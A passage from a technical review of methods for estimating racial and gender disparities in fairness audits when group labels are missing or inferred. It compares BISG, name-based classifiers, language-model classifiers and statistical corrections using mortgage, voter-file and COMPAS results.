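As written, the algorithm labels too many people who are hard to classify, so the error rates measured on them will tend to be too high for everyone else. The experiment on the Adult data avoided this by replacing the predicted group with the true one for each selected person and keeping the predictions for the rest. Selecting people whose predicted group was uncertain then gave an accurate estimate with far fewer labels than selecting people at random. Estimates from the labelled people alone were much worse.

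The researchers offer no theoretical guarantee for the algorithm. It relies on the classifier having low confidence in the labels it gets wrong. Wrong labels with high confidence come late in the queue, and the error rates could stop changing before the auditor reaches them.

### Three classifiers and no labels

Zhu and colleagues estimate error rates without any true labels, by comparing the output of three attribute classifiers. If the classifiers make their mistakes independently, any agreement beyond chance must come from the true group. Suppose for simplicity that all three have the same error rates, and let p be the share of people in group a. Then

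share labelled a by one given classifier = p × [1 − e(a)] + (1 − p) × e(b)

share labelled a by two given classifiers = p × [1 − e(a)]² + (1 − p) × e(b)²

share labelled a by all three = p × [1 − e(a)]³ + (1 − p) × e(b)³

The auditor can measure the three shares on the left, which leaves three equations in three unknowns. If the shares are 60%, 42% and 31.8%, then 60% of people belong to group a, and the classifiers mislabel 20% of group a and 30% of group b. Swapping the names of the groups gives a second solution, but the method rules it out by assuming that the classifiers are not worse than guessing. Two classifiers would not be enough, because they provide only the first two equations.

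In the full algorithm, the three classifiers label everyone, and the auditor calculates the uncorrected rate of favourable decisions for each labelled group. The auditor then solves the equations for the error rates and group shares, and inverts the error rates to correct these rates of favourable decisions. The auditor can solve the equations separately for people with favourable and unfavourable decisions, which allows errors to depend on decisions. In place of the missing labels, the algorithm relies on the assumption that the three classifiers' mistakes are unrelated to each other within each group.

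This fails, for example, if the three classifiers are copies of one another. They would always agree, so all three shares would be 60%, the equations would return error rates of zero, and the auditor would make no correction. Classifiers that share only some of their mistakes will also look more accurate than they are, so the correction will be too small.

Zhu and colleagues suggest roughly checking the assumption by testing statistically whether the classifiers' predictions are related. But the predictions of any useful classifiers are related, because they all depend on the true group. Distinguishing this relationship from one caused by shared mistakes requires people whose group is known.

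The researchers applied the method to their COMPAS audits of seven models, using three classifiers that predict race from names. These averaged 68.85% accuracy, and the researchers consider such weak classifiers better for privacy. The table gives the range of errors across the seven models, as percentages of the true gap.

| Estimate | Demographic disparity | True positive rate disparity |
|---|---|---|
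| Hard labels, uncorrected | 41–51 | 49–60 |
| Corrected, one set of error rates | 11–31 | 6–29 |
| Corrected, separate error rates for each decision | 15–45 | 24–64 |

A single set of error rates improved every estimate, even though using it means assuming that errors are independent of decisions. Separate error rates are better in theory but often made little difference, and for two models they made the estimates of demographic disparity slightly less accurate. Zhu and colleagues say this is because the classifiers' errors were not independent within each set of decisions.

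All seven estimates of demographic disparity were still too low after correction with one set of error rates. Mistakes shared between classifiers would have this effect, and they are likely when the classifiers all take the same names as input. The correction also left the models in nearly the same order, because it raised every estimate by a similar proportion, between 38% and 51%. The support vector machine still had the second-smallest estimate, so an auditor choosing among the models would have been misled about as much as before.

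The researchers also tried the method in their smile-detection experiment. They had only one classifier for sex, so they simulated the other two. For each photograph, they took the classifier's labels for the two most similar faces, assuming these people were of the same sex. As before, they lowered the accuracy by flipping labels at random. They used six face-recognition models to judge similarity. The table gives the errors in demographic disparity for one of these models, as percentages of the true gap.

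| Accuracy | Uncorrected | One set of error rates | Separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.6% | 15.3 | 21.7 | 7.3 |
| 82.4% | 7.4 | 20.6 | 5.1 |
| 75.5% | 30.2 | 24.3 | 13.1 |
| 65.4% | 51.3 | 19.4 | 10.5 |
| 58.5% | 77.8 | 9.4 | 19.8 |

With one set of error rates, the correction made the estimates from the two most accurate classifiers worse. The original classifier had overstated the gap, and the correction could only enlarge the estimate, as in the Adult data. The correction helped once random flips had shrunk the estimate well below the true gap.

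Correcting with separate error rates worked much better here than in COMPAS, but the added mistakes were random by design, which suits the method. The method also became unstable at the lowest accuracy. When the researchers judged similarity with a different face-recognition model, the method's error at 58.5% accuracy was 117% of the true gap, worse than with no correction.

Zhu and colleagues trained a new model to spot the original classifier's wrong labels, but the error barely changed, going from 15.3% to 15.4%. They attribute this to the new model learning to reproduce the classifier's mistakes along with its correct labels, so that it finds almost nothing to correct.

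### Estimating group shares directly

An auditor who needs only each group's share of the people who received a given decision can estimate that share directly, without having to label individuals correctly. This is called quantification, and Fabris and colleagues brought its methods to fairness audits. As in their comparison of hard and soft estimates, they train one estimator for people who received favourable decisions and another for the rest, using a small auxiliary dataset in which people's groups are known.

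Hard assignment and soft re-weighting are both simple forms of quantification. Adjusted versions of both use the inversion formula. The adjusted hard version uses error rates from the auxiliary data, and the adjusted soft version replaces these with the average group probability among members of each group.

Another method, SLD, updates the probabilities instead. Suppose that 80% of group a and 20% of group b own their homes, and that the classifier learned this from equal numbers of each group. It gives homeowners an 80% probability of belonging to a, and everyone else 20%. If 90% of the audited people are from group a, then 74% of them own their homes, and their probabilities of belonging to a average only 64%. SLD takes 64% as the new starting share for group a, recalculates everyone's probability by Bayes' rule, and averages again. With each repetition the average rises, to 73%, then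 78%, and eventually the correct 90%. Inversion calculates the 90% in one step, as (74 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20).

Another method, HDy, uses the whole distribution of group probabilities. It finds the mixture of the distributions for groups a and b that best matches the distribution in the audit.

The corrected methods allow the groups' shares to differ between the auxiliary data and the audit data, but assume that members of the same group who received the same decision have the same distribution of features in both. In the example, 80% of group a must still own their homes. If only 70% do in the audited population, and group b is unchanged, homeowners make up 65% of the total, and both inversion and SLD estimate group a's share as 75% instead of 90%.

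Fabris and colleagues tested the methods on income (Adult), credit card and reoffending data. They changed the group shares in either the audited or the auxiliary data, sometimes so strongly that the gap between groups in Adult ranged from −70 to +90 points. The table gives average errors, in percentage points, for two of these datasets, with logistic regression used to predict sex.

| Method | Adult, no shift | Adult, audit shifted | Adult, auxiliary data shifted | Credit cards, no shift | Credit cards, audit shifted | Credit cards, auxiliary data shifted |
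|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 12.0 | 38.2 | 23.0 | 17.7 | 34.5 | 42.9 |
| Soft re-weighting | 1.2 | 29.9 | 21.3 | 1.6 | 32.5 | 20.4 |
| Hard labels, inverted | 8.3 | 10.3 | 15.9 | 33.7 | 34.1 | 53.5 |
| Soft re-weighting, inverted | 5.5 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 29.9 | 25.9 | 51.2 |
| HDy | 4.7 | 11.0 | 21.9 | 5.7 | 25.1 | 22.2 |
| SLD | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 19.0 | 17.1 |

Without a shift, soft re-weighting was best, and every correction to it made it worse. With a shift, SLD was best in both datasets and in COMPAS, but its errors of 17 to 19 points in the credit card data are still too large for most audits. The researchers produced the shifts by resampling people within each group and decision, so only the shares changed and the methods' main assumption held. In real populations, the members of each group may change too, and the errors could be larger.

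The inverted estimates did badly in the credit card data because payment records are weak predictors of a customer's sex, which makes the divisor small. A small auxiliary dataset makes the problem worse because the auditor has to estimate the divisor from it. In the Adult data, with a heavily shifted auxiliary set of 1,000 people, inverted hard labels sometimes gave gaps of −100 or +100 points when the true gap was 30.

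Changes to the audited model were much easier to handle. When Fabris and colleagues retrained it on distorted data but kept the same auxiliary and audited people, soft re-weighting was off by about one point in the Adult and credit card datasets, and by under three in COMPAS. The auditor still has to run the new model on the auxiliary data and retrain the estimators. Results under a shift also followed a similar pattern for a model trained to have a small gap.

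Using one estimator for all decisions took less work, but it made both SLD and inverted soft re-weighting perform considerably worse, sometimes worse than plain counts of hard labels. In the COMPAS audits by Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, a single set of error rates worked better than separate ones. The results probably differ because Fabris and colleagues had true labels for people with each decision, while Zhu and colleagues had to infer separate error rates from patterns of agreement.

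Quantification is the clearest example here of a method that can estimate the gap between groups accurately even when individual labels are inaccurate. In the shifted Adult data, inverted soft re-weighting estimated group shares well even when the underlying classifier labelled individuals less accurately than chance.

### Predictions combined with a random sample

A labelled random sample can also correct predictions without any assumption about how the classifier errs. In prediction-powered inference, a model supplies predictions for everyone, and the auditor uses a small labelled sample to measure their average error. The auditor then subtracts this error from the estimate for the whole dataset.

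Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, developed a related method for medical audits in which each patient's group is known but the true outcome is usually missing, because doctors would have to read a scan or notes to determine it. Within each group, the method fits a regression on the labelled patients that predicts the outcome from the audited model's score and decision, and from other patient data. It then estimates the gap between groups using the predicted outcomes for all the unlabelled patients. Because the regression includes the decision, its errors average out to zero among patients who received the same decision, and in large samples the estimated gap is right even if the regression has the wrong form. In two audits, of health records and medical images, the variance was about half that of an estimate from the labelled patients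 alone.

Gao and Gronsbell contrast this with an earlier method that assumes a particular statistical model of the scores. If that model is wrong, the method can give a very precise but wrong estimate.

The same arithmetic applies when the group is missing. Under the town's policy that favours a, the 100 approved people's probabilities of belonging to group a add up to 60.8, but 65 of them are actually members. In a random sample of approved people with known groups, actual membership would exceed this probability by an average of 0.042 per person. Adding 100 × 0.042 to 60.8 gives 65. The auditor corrects the total for refused applicants in the same way and obtains the true gap of 30 points, apart from sampling error.

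With this method, a more accurate attribute classifier predictably reduces random error. In the town, where the classifier is right for 70% of people, the variance of the estimated number of approved people from group a is 8% lower than with the labelled sample alone. If the neighbourhoods were split 95 to 5, the variance would be 73% lower. A poor classifier makes the correction less useful but does not bias the estimate.

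This approach assumes that the labelled people are a random sample, but people who volunteer their demographic information often are not. Fabris and colleagues cite a field study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and Black patients were less comfortable than White ones. They add that people who expect a refusal may be especially reluctant to answer.

The correction can be much less accurate when people's reluctance to state their group depends on the decision as well as the group. If members of b in the town were half as likely as members of a to state their group, whatever the lender decided, the corrected gap would be 29 points, close to the true 30. If only the refused members of b were half as likely to answer, the corrected gap would be 15 points, further from the true gap than the uncorrected soft estimate of 21.6.

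## How accurate attribute classifiers are, and for whom

BISG is good at ranking people by how likely they are to belong to a racial group. It is less reliable for labelling individuals, and it misses members of some groups far more often than others. Researchers have tested it against mortgage, health and voter records in which people reported their own race.

### BISG on mortgage and health records

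The CFPB's sample of 190,435 mortgage applications, from 2011 and 2012, shows how well BISG works for each group.

The ranking score in the table is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a group has a higher BISG probability of belonging to that group than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing would score 50%. The last column compares the sum of the BISG probabilities with the number of applicants who reported belonging to the group.

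| Reported group | Applicants | Ranking score | Members with a probability of at least 80% | Error in estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 94% | 88% | −4% |
| Black | 11,871 | 95% | 39% | +20% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 94% | 65% | +4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 97% | 73% | +11% |
| Multiracial | 741 | 68% | 0% | +252% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 68% | 0.4% | +74% |

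An auditor who counted applicants as Black only if the classifier gave them at least an 80% probability of being Black would miss 61% of the Black applicants, even though the classifier's ranking score is 95%. The classifier gives most applicants a probability below 10%, so a Black applicant with a probability of 40% still ranks above nearly all other applicants.

Surnames are the main reason for the low share. The correlation between reported race and a probability based on surname alone was 0.78 for Hispanic applicants but only 0.40 for Black applicants, because Black and White Americans share many surnames. Address was more informative for Black applicants, with a correlation of 0.58. Combining surname and address raised the correlation to 0.70, the same value that Elliott and colleagues had found among health-plan members. In the health plan, the correlations were 0.82 for Hispanic members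 and 0.02 for multiracial members. *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) also found that BISG predicted the race of mortgage applicants better than surname or address alone.

### Who gets the wrong label

In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2024) tested BISG on the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina. They used Imai and Khanna's 2016 version for voter records, which combines surname, census tract and party. They gave each voter the most likely label, and about 15% of the labels in each state were wrong, close to Imai and Khanna's results. The table shows the percentage of each group that the method mislabeled. The last column gives the results of a correction described below.

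| Self-reported race | Share of Florida voters | Missed, Florida | Share of North Carolina voters | Missed, North Carolina | Missed, North Carolina, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64.8 | 6.7 | 71.2 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Black | 13.8 | 33.5 | 23.0 | 34.1 | 27.1 |
| Hispanic | 16.8 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| Asian | 2.0 | 47.5 | 1.3 | 34.0 | 34.8 |
| Other | 2.7 | 99.7 | 1.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 |

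Overall accuracy mostly reflects how well the method labels White voters. Labelling every voter in North Carolina as White would be 71% accurate.

Within a group, errors depend on where people live. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. In an area where 5% of adults are Black and 95% are White, BISG gives a person with that surname about a 23% chance of being Black. In an area split equally between the two groups, the probability is about 85%, because Black people make up a much smaller share of the country than of that area. The method therefore tends to miss Black people in mostly White areas.

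Those areas are often richer. Argyle and Barber found that the method missed about half of Black voters in census tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of them in the wealthiest tracts. It misclassified white voters most often in the poorest tracts. In a lending audit, the applicants labelled Black would therefore tend to be poorer than Black applicants in general.

Women change their surname when they marry more often than men do, and a woman who takes the name of a husband from another group becomes harder to classify. Argyle and Barber found that the method was particularly likely to misclassify minority women.

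People with rare surnames also get weaker predictions. The 2020 census table lists 156,620 surnames. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* shows that when a surname is missing from the table, the usual fallback is to use the racial make-up of the person's area as their predicted race probabilities.

To reduce these errors, Argyle and Barber trained a random forest on Florida voters, using the BISG probabilities and other facts about the voters and their neighbourhoods. They gave extra weight to errors on smaller groups. In North Carolina, the model missed fewer Black voters but slightly more White and Asian ones, and it still missed almost everyone in the "other" category.

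### Errors in predicting gender and race from names

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed 19,924 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals. They compared respondents' own descriptions of their gender and race with predictions from eight widely used tools, four for each attribute.

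The most popular tool for inferring gender from names, genderize.io, misclassified 4.6% of authors overall, but misclassified women 3.5 times as often as men. Its error rate was 13% for Chinese men and 43% for Chinese women. Writing Chinese names in the Latin alphabet removes information about gender. For example, 张伟 is a masculine name and 张薇 a feminine one, but both become "Zhang Wei", and more training data could not recover the difference. The tool also misclassified every non-binary author, since it has no such category.

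The best tool for predicting race, predictrace, was wrong for 14% of authors, even counting partly correct predictions as correct. The error rate was below 10% for White and Asian authors, but between 55% and 80% for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African authors. Error rates were about the same for men and women overall, but among misclassified authors, 15% of women and 7% of men had published under a different surname.

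### Why the most likely label miscounts whole groups

Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 residents each, and group b makes up 40% of one and 10% of the other. An auditor who knows these shares has perfectly calibrated probabilities. But if the auditor assigns each person to their most likely group, all 200 are labelled a, and the count misses all 50 members of b. Adding up the probabilities would give the correct total of 50.

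Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) call this error discretization bias in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*. They proved that if the probabilities are calibrated, labels cannot overstate a group's share of the population by more than the average probability the classifier gives to wrong groups. In the example, that limit is 33 percentage points and the actual overstatement is 25. A better classifier lowers the limit, but only a perfect one guarantees correct totals.

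TargetSmart, a company that sells voter data to political campaigns, estimates the probability that a voter belongs to each racial group. When 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race were each labeled with their most likely race, the labels undercounted Black voters by 28.2%, or more than 400,000 people. The company's probabilities were too low, which accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall, and converting them to labels accounted for the other 11.9. The labels also undercounted Asian voters by 20.1% and Hispanic voters by 14.9%, and overcounted White voters by 10.1%.

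The labels overcount the largest group in an area, whichever it is. In almost all of the country, they undercounted voters of colour relative to the company's own probabilities. In Hawaii, where Asian voters are the largest group, the labels overcounted them.

Dong and colleagues compared several ways of assigning labels in North Carolina. The last column shows the sum of the absolute errors in the groups' shares.

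| Rule | Voters labelled | Accuracy among those labelled | Total error in group shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely group | 100% | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| Most likely group, if at least 80% likely | 67.9% | 92.8% | 35.2 points |
| Random draw from each person's probabilities | 100% | 77.6% | 7.4 points |
| Labels matched to the summed probabilities | 100% | 84.1% | 7.4 points |

The rule with the most accurate labels had by far the worst group totals, because it left out the people who were hard to classify. The matching rule labels all voters together, using the most accurate labels that give each group the total implied by the probabilities. It removed the error from converting probabilities to labels and reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points. The remaining error of 7.4 points comes from the probabilities.

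*ℓBISG* reports a similar effect for standard BISG in the 2026 Florida voter file. Assigning each voter to their most likely group overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

Dong and colleagues recommend using the probabilities directly where the task allows it. If a task needs a single label for each person, matched labels are an alternative, but a correct disparity estimate also requires the right group totals among the people who received each decision.

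### Probabilities from the wrong population

The CFPB's mortgage data also show miscalibration for groups besides Hispanic applicants. Applicants to whom BISG assigned a 50% to 60% probability of being Black had an average probability of 55%, but only 44% reported being Black. BISG underestimated the share of White applicants among those it gave less than a 10% probability of being White. Their average probability was 2.5%, but 10.5% were White.

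Gender predictions have the same problem. Lockhart and colleagues point out that women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. Predictions based on first-name statistics for the whole association would probably undercount women in the first section and overcount them in the second.

A simple correction would use Bayes' rule to scale the odds to fit the new population. With the Hispanic shares given earlier, 14% of US adults and 7% of mortgage applicants, it would multiply each applicant's odds of being Hispanic by about 0.46, turning a probability of 55% into 36%. This overcorrects, since the true share in that band was 47%. Scaling the odds counts much of the difference between the populations twice, because the applicants' surnames and addresses already reflect most of it. Before any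 correction, BISG estimated that 6.1% of the sample was Hispanic, close to the reported 5.8%.

Greengard and Gelman propose a different method in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023). It uses raking, which repeatedly rescales a table until its totals match known ones. The known totals include the number of people with each surname in each place, taken from voter files. This reduces the error from assuming that surname and place are independent within a racial group. Voter files do not show who applies for loans, so a lending auditor still needs some applicants whose race is known to check the result.

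### Language models and photographs

Large language models can predict race from a name without special training. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested 35 of them on race-balanced samples of 2,000 voters from each of four southern states, giving each model the voters' full names and locations. The table shows the accuracy of BISG and some of the models, in percent.

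| Classifier | Florida | North Carolina | Alabama | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG | 67.4 | 69.5 | 64.6 | 62.8 |
| BISG with first and middle names | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 79.7 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 73.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.2 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 57.5 |

BISG is much less accurate on this balanced sample than on the full voter files, where its accuracy is 85%, largely because White voters, whom it labels best, make up a smaller share of the sample.

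Thirty of the 35 language models beat standard BISG in every state. That comparison favours the models, since standard BISG doesn't use first names. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the BISG version with first and middle names in all four states when each model ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports an earlier test of classifiers on 10,000 Florida voters, 2,500 from each of four groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that the classifiers labelled correctly.

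| Classifier | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG, surname and county | 86.8 | 48.8 | 88.8 | 48.5 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.6 | 48.9 | 91.4 | 51.2 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4 | 81.7 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 83.8 |

GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than BISG overall but failed to identify just as many Black voters. Gemini 3 Flash identified far more of them. First names probably account for much of the improvement over BISG. Without first names, GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell from 78.5% to 69.9%, close to BISG's. BISG also used only the voter's county, a much coarser location than the block groups the CFPB uses.

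More capable models can be less accurate at predicting race. GPT-5.4 mini classified 73% of voters correctly with reasoning off, but only 33% with reasoning set to high, when it labelled 91% of a balanced sample as White. An auditor therefore needs to test the exact model and settings on people whose race is known.

Language models are also less convenient for soft re-weighting, because many give a label without a probability. Dasanaike measured calibration in Florida by the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, which was 0.16 for GPT-4o's own probabilities and 0.10 for BISG. A small classifier trained on labels from a language model did best, at 0.03. With the language models, the link between errors and neighbourhood income was about half as strong as with BISG for Black voters in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, but no weaker for Hispanic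 voters.

A language model can also write lists of typical surnames for each group. *ℓBISG* combines such lists with the racial make-up of each area. In Florida, this worked nearly as well as standard BISG for White and Hispanic voters, but less well for Black and Asian voters. Only 17% of the voters with a surname on the Asian list were Asian. The list included "Lee", for example, although most Florida voters with that surname are White or Black.

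Photographs can add information. On a set of US elected officials with known race, a model that combined names and face images classified 88.8% correctly, compared with 84.5% for BISG. Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 90.4% correctly using only names and places, but this result may not carry over to private individuals because its training data could have included text about some of these officials. Face classifiers are also more accurate for some groups than others. Lockhart and colleagues cite research in which tools that predict gender from faces were least accurate for dark-skinned women.

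### The limits of self-reported labels

All these accuracy figures treat the recorded race or gender as correct, but records from different sources can disagree even when none of them are predictions. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2021) compared ethnicity in administrative records with the same people's answers in the 2011 census. The two matched for 90.7% of people in hospital records and 92.4% of people in school records. Among people with a stated ethnicity, 9.9% had more than one recorded. A classifier that agrees with one source 95% of the time may therefore agree less often with another.

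Some test data contain errors. Dasanaike had an AI agent check the race of 108 local officials against web sources, and it found that four were mislabelled in the original dataset. Other test data may themselves be predictions. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) describes a 2014 report on car lending that criticised BISG for differing substantially from commercial demographic data. Commercial data can consist of predictions, as TargetSmart's labels do, so a disagreement does not show which source is wrong.

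A classifier is also wrong about everyone whose group is not among its categories. The labels in TargetSmart's file have no "other" group, so Dong and colleagues excluded the 138,541 North Carolina voters who had chosen it.

Dong and colleagues also excluded 2.3 million North Carolina voters who didn't report their race, about a quarter of the file. The 84.4% accuracy of the most likely labels therefore applies only to voters who did report it. If the labels were wrong for every excluded voter, accuracy across both groups would be 62%, and if they were right for every one, it would be 89%. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but we can't tell where from the voter file.

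Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, argues that an audit should publish each result next to a baseline showing how much the result varies even when no labels are missing. In Tomar's experiments, each audit compared five ways of training or adjusting a model on US census survey data and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of cases, but rerunning the audit with complete labels, a new random seed and a new sample changed it in 53.8%.

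The experiments show that rankings of small groups are unstable. With complete labels, the combination of race and sex for which the model was least accurate changed in 58.4% of reruns. Similar caution applies to error rates for small groups in tests of attribute classifiers, such as the 73 Filipino authors in the race predictions of Lockhart and colleagues. The experiments do not show how far missing labels distort a measured gap, because they hid labels only from the methods being compared and used them to measure the gaps.

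## Estimated gaps checked against self-reported race

Comparing an estimated gap with the gap calculated from self-reported race shows the error of the whole method, including any mistakes that partly cancel out. The largest such tests use mortgage applications and voter files.

### Mortgage approvals

Chen and colleagues compared hard assignment and soft re-weighting on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records omit names, so the only proxy variable was the applicant's census tract, which gave everyone in a tract the same group probabilities. In one tract in Autauga County, Alabama, 86% of adults were White, 10% Black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander. Hard assignment labels every applicant from that tract White at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8 and drops them all at a threshold of 0.9.

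Hard assignment overstated the gaps in approval rates between White and Black applicants and between White and Hispanic applicants, because it estimated the White rate accurately but underestimated the Black and Hispanic rates. Higher thresholds overstated the gaps more. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased the share of unlabeled applicants from 6.5% to 63%.

The main cause of the error was where people lived. Black and Hispanic applicants from tracts where their own group passed the threshold had lower approval rates than those who lived elsewhere, and these tracts also tended to have lower incomes. Hard assignment counts the applicants from these tracts as members of their group but misses those who lived elsewhere. Mislabelling White applicants partly offset the error. They were approved more often than their Black and Hispanic neighbours, so labelling some of them Black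 or Hispanic raised those groups' estimated approval rates. The effect of location was stronger, and the difference between the two effects grew with the threshold.

Soft re-weighting understated both gaps. It misses differences between applicants in the same tract, and most people lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than Black or Hispanic applicants. Chen and colleagues also simulated approvals that depended only on the applicant's income band, and predicted race from the same bands. In that simulation, soft re-weighting had no statistical bias, as their formula implies.

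For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, by contrast, hard assignment sometimes overstated and sometimes understated the gap with White applicants, while soft re-weighting understated it very slightly. These applicants were more likely to live in racially mixed areas, and their average economic position was closer to that of White applicants. Far fewer of them lived in tracts where they did worse than their White neighbours, so the disparity that soft re-weighting misses was small.

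Baines and Courchane (2014), in *Fair Lending*, and Zhang both tested BISG on mortgage records and found that it overestimated gaps. The American Financial Services Association, a trade group for consumer lenders, commissioned *Fair Lending* and had an interest in showing that the method exaggerates discrimination, but Zhang's similar finding makes the result harder to dismiss on those grounds. Chen and colleagues set out to explain these overestimates and attribute them largely to location, since BISG uses applicants' addresses as well as their surnames. This is an inference, because they had no surnames and could not run BISG themselves.

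### Predicted turnout in six states

Elzayn and colleagues ran a test that is closer to an audit of a machine learning model. They trained models to predict who would vote in the 2016 US general election, using sex, age, household income, home value and three facts about the local area. They then measured gaps between Black voters and other voters in six states whose voter files record race: North Carolina, South Carolina, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana and Alabama.

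For each state, the researchers took 150,000 people from outside the training data and treated race as known for only 1,500 of them, or 1%. They used those 1,500 to check the two covariance signs that their bracket depends on, then calculated the soft and regression estimates on all 150,000.

The attribute classifier used first name, surname and census block group where possible, and less information for people with rare names. If it labelled people Black when the probability exceeded 0.5, it would label 80% to 89% of people correctly, depending on the state, but would identify only 30% to 52% of Black voters. Its probabilities also tended to be too high. The bracket nevertheless contained the true gap in every test, once the researchers allowed for sampling error. The tests covered demographic, true positive rate and false positive rate disparity in all six states, for both a logistic regression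 and a random forest.

The brackets were on average 3.8 times narrower, and at best 5.5 times narrower, than the ranges from Kallus and colleagues' method for separate datasets. Those ranges ran from about −50 to +50 points, so they could not show which group had the higher rate, while the brackets almost always could. Much of this advantage comes from using the labelled people's data on how race relates to the predictions, which the method for separate datasets does not use.

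An auditor could also use the 1,500 labelled people to estimate disparity directly, without an attribute classifier. Black voters made up between 14% and 33% of each state's file. If the labelled people are a random sample, a direct comparison of demographic disparity would have a 95% margin of error of at most about 7 points in Florida and 5 points in Georgia. An auditor with that many labels should calculate this simpler estimate too, because the bracket is useful only if it adds information to the direct comparison. It can add more for true positive rates, because there the direct comparison can use only the labelled people who voted.

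### Using surnames to recover the gap

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* introduced BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), which uses BISG probabilities and needs no data labelled with people's race. The method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics.

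For party registration, BIRDiE requires White voters named Smith to register as Democrats at the same rate as White voters named Thomas in the same area. Soft re-weighting instead requires White voters named Smith to do so at the same rate as Black voters named Smith in the same area. BIRDiE's assumption is much easier to believe because it allows registration rates to differ by race among voters with the same surname and area.

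Suppose that a census tract has 100 voters with one surname, of whom 10% are Black, and 100 with another surname, of whom 80% are Black. Everyone else in the tract is White. The records show 36 Democrats with the first surname and 78 with the second. Let w be the share of White voters who are Democrats and b the share of Black voters who are. If surname makes no difference once race is known, then

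0.9w + 0.1b = 0.36

0.2w + 0.8b = 0.78

The only solution is w = 0.30 and b = 0.90, a gap of 60 points. Soft re-weighting gives 30 points for the same data, and labelling everyone with their most likely race gives 42. Real data contain thousands of surnames, so there are many more equations than unknowns. But BIRDiE needs some variation in surnames. In the town with two neighbourhoods, where the auditor knew only addresses, everyone in a neighbourhood had the same group probability, so BIRDiE would have had no variation from which to estimate the gap.

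Solving the equations directly can produce impossible answers in small samples, such as a rate above 100%. BIRDiE therefore uses a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100%, and fits it in four steps:

1. Start with each person's BISG probabilities and a first guess at each group's rate in each place.
2. Use the person's outcome to update their probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. Recalculate each group's rate by counting everyone in proportion to the updated probabilities.
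4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rates stop changing.

The update in step 2 is

new pᵢ(r) = pᵢ(r) × P(Yᵢ | r, g) ÷ Σ [pᵢ(r′) × P(Yᵢ | r′, g)]

Here pᵢ(r) is person i's BISG probability of belonging to group r, and P(Yᵢ | r, g) is the current estimate of how common that person's outcome is in group r in place g. The sum runs over all groups r′. In the example, one round starting from the soft estimates raises the estimated gap from 30 to 44 points, and further rounds bring it to 60. Each round raises Democrats' probabilities of being Black, which raises the estimated rate for Black people in the next round.

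If the assumptions hold, the final probabilities add up to the correct group totals for each outcome. This is the "mean consistency" that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues sought using labelled mortgage applicants. BIRDiE achieves it using only differences between surnames.

The method can go wrong if surnames carry information about the outcome beyond race. In the example, suppose half of the White voters with the second surname are Democrats, instead of 30%. That surname would then have 82 Democrats, and the equations would give a gap of about 66 points when the true gap is 56. A lender that discriminates against applicants with typically Black surnames would also violate the assumption. So would differences between immigrant communities within one racial category. For example, the census may classify people with Indian surnames and people with Vietnamese surnames as Asian, but the two groups'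 average incomes differ.

### Party registration in North Carolina

BIRDiE was tested on one million voters from North Carolina's October 2022 file. The 22.1% of records that lacked race or could not be matched to a second voter file containing census locations had already been removed. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats.

Soft re-weighting estimated this gap at 24.1 points, less than half its true size. Labelling each voter with their most likely race gave 32.5 points. BIRDiE gave 47.9 points when it estimated each area's rates separately, and 48.5 when it assumed that areas resemble one another to some extent, which helps where a group has few members. The second BIRDiE estimate was still 6 points too low, but its error was 80% smaller than that of soft re-weighting.

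All these estimates used the same BISG probabilities, which identified the right race for 79.6% of voters with the voter's census block and 76.2% with only the county. The error in party registration rates differed little between the two under any of the methods. The comparison shows that changing how one uses the predictions can matter far more than using a more precise address. Because the change in accuracy was small, the effect of a much better or worse classifier remains unknown from this comparison.

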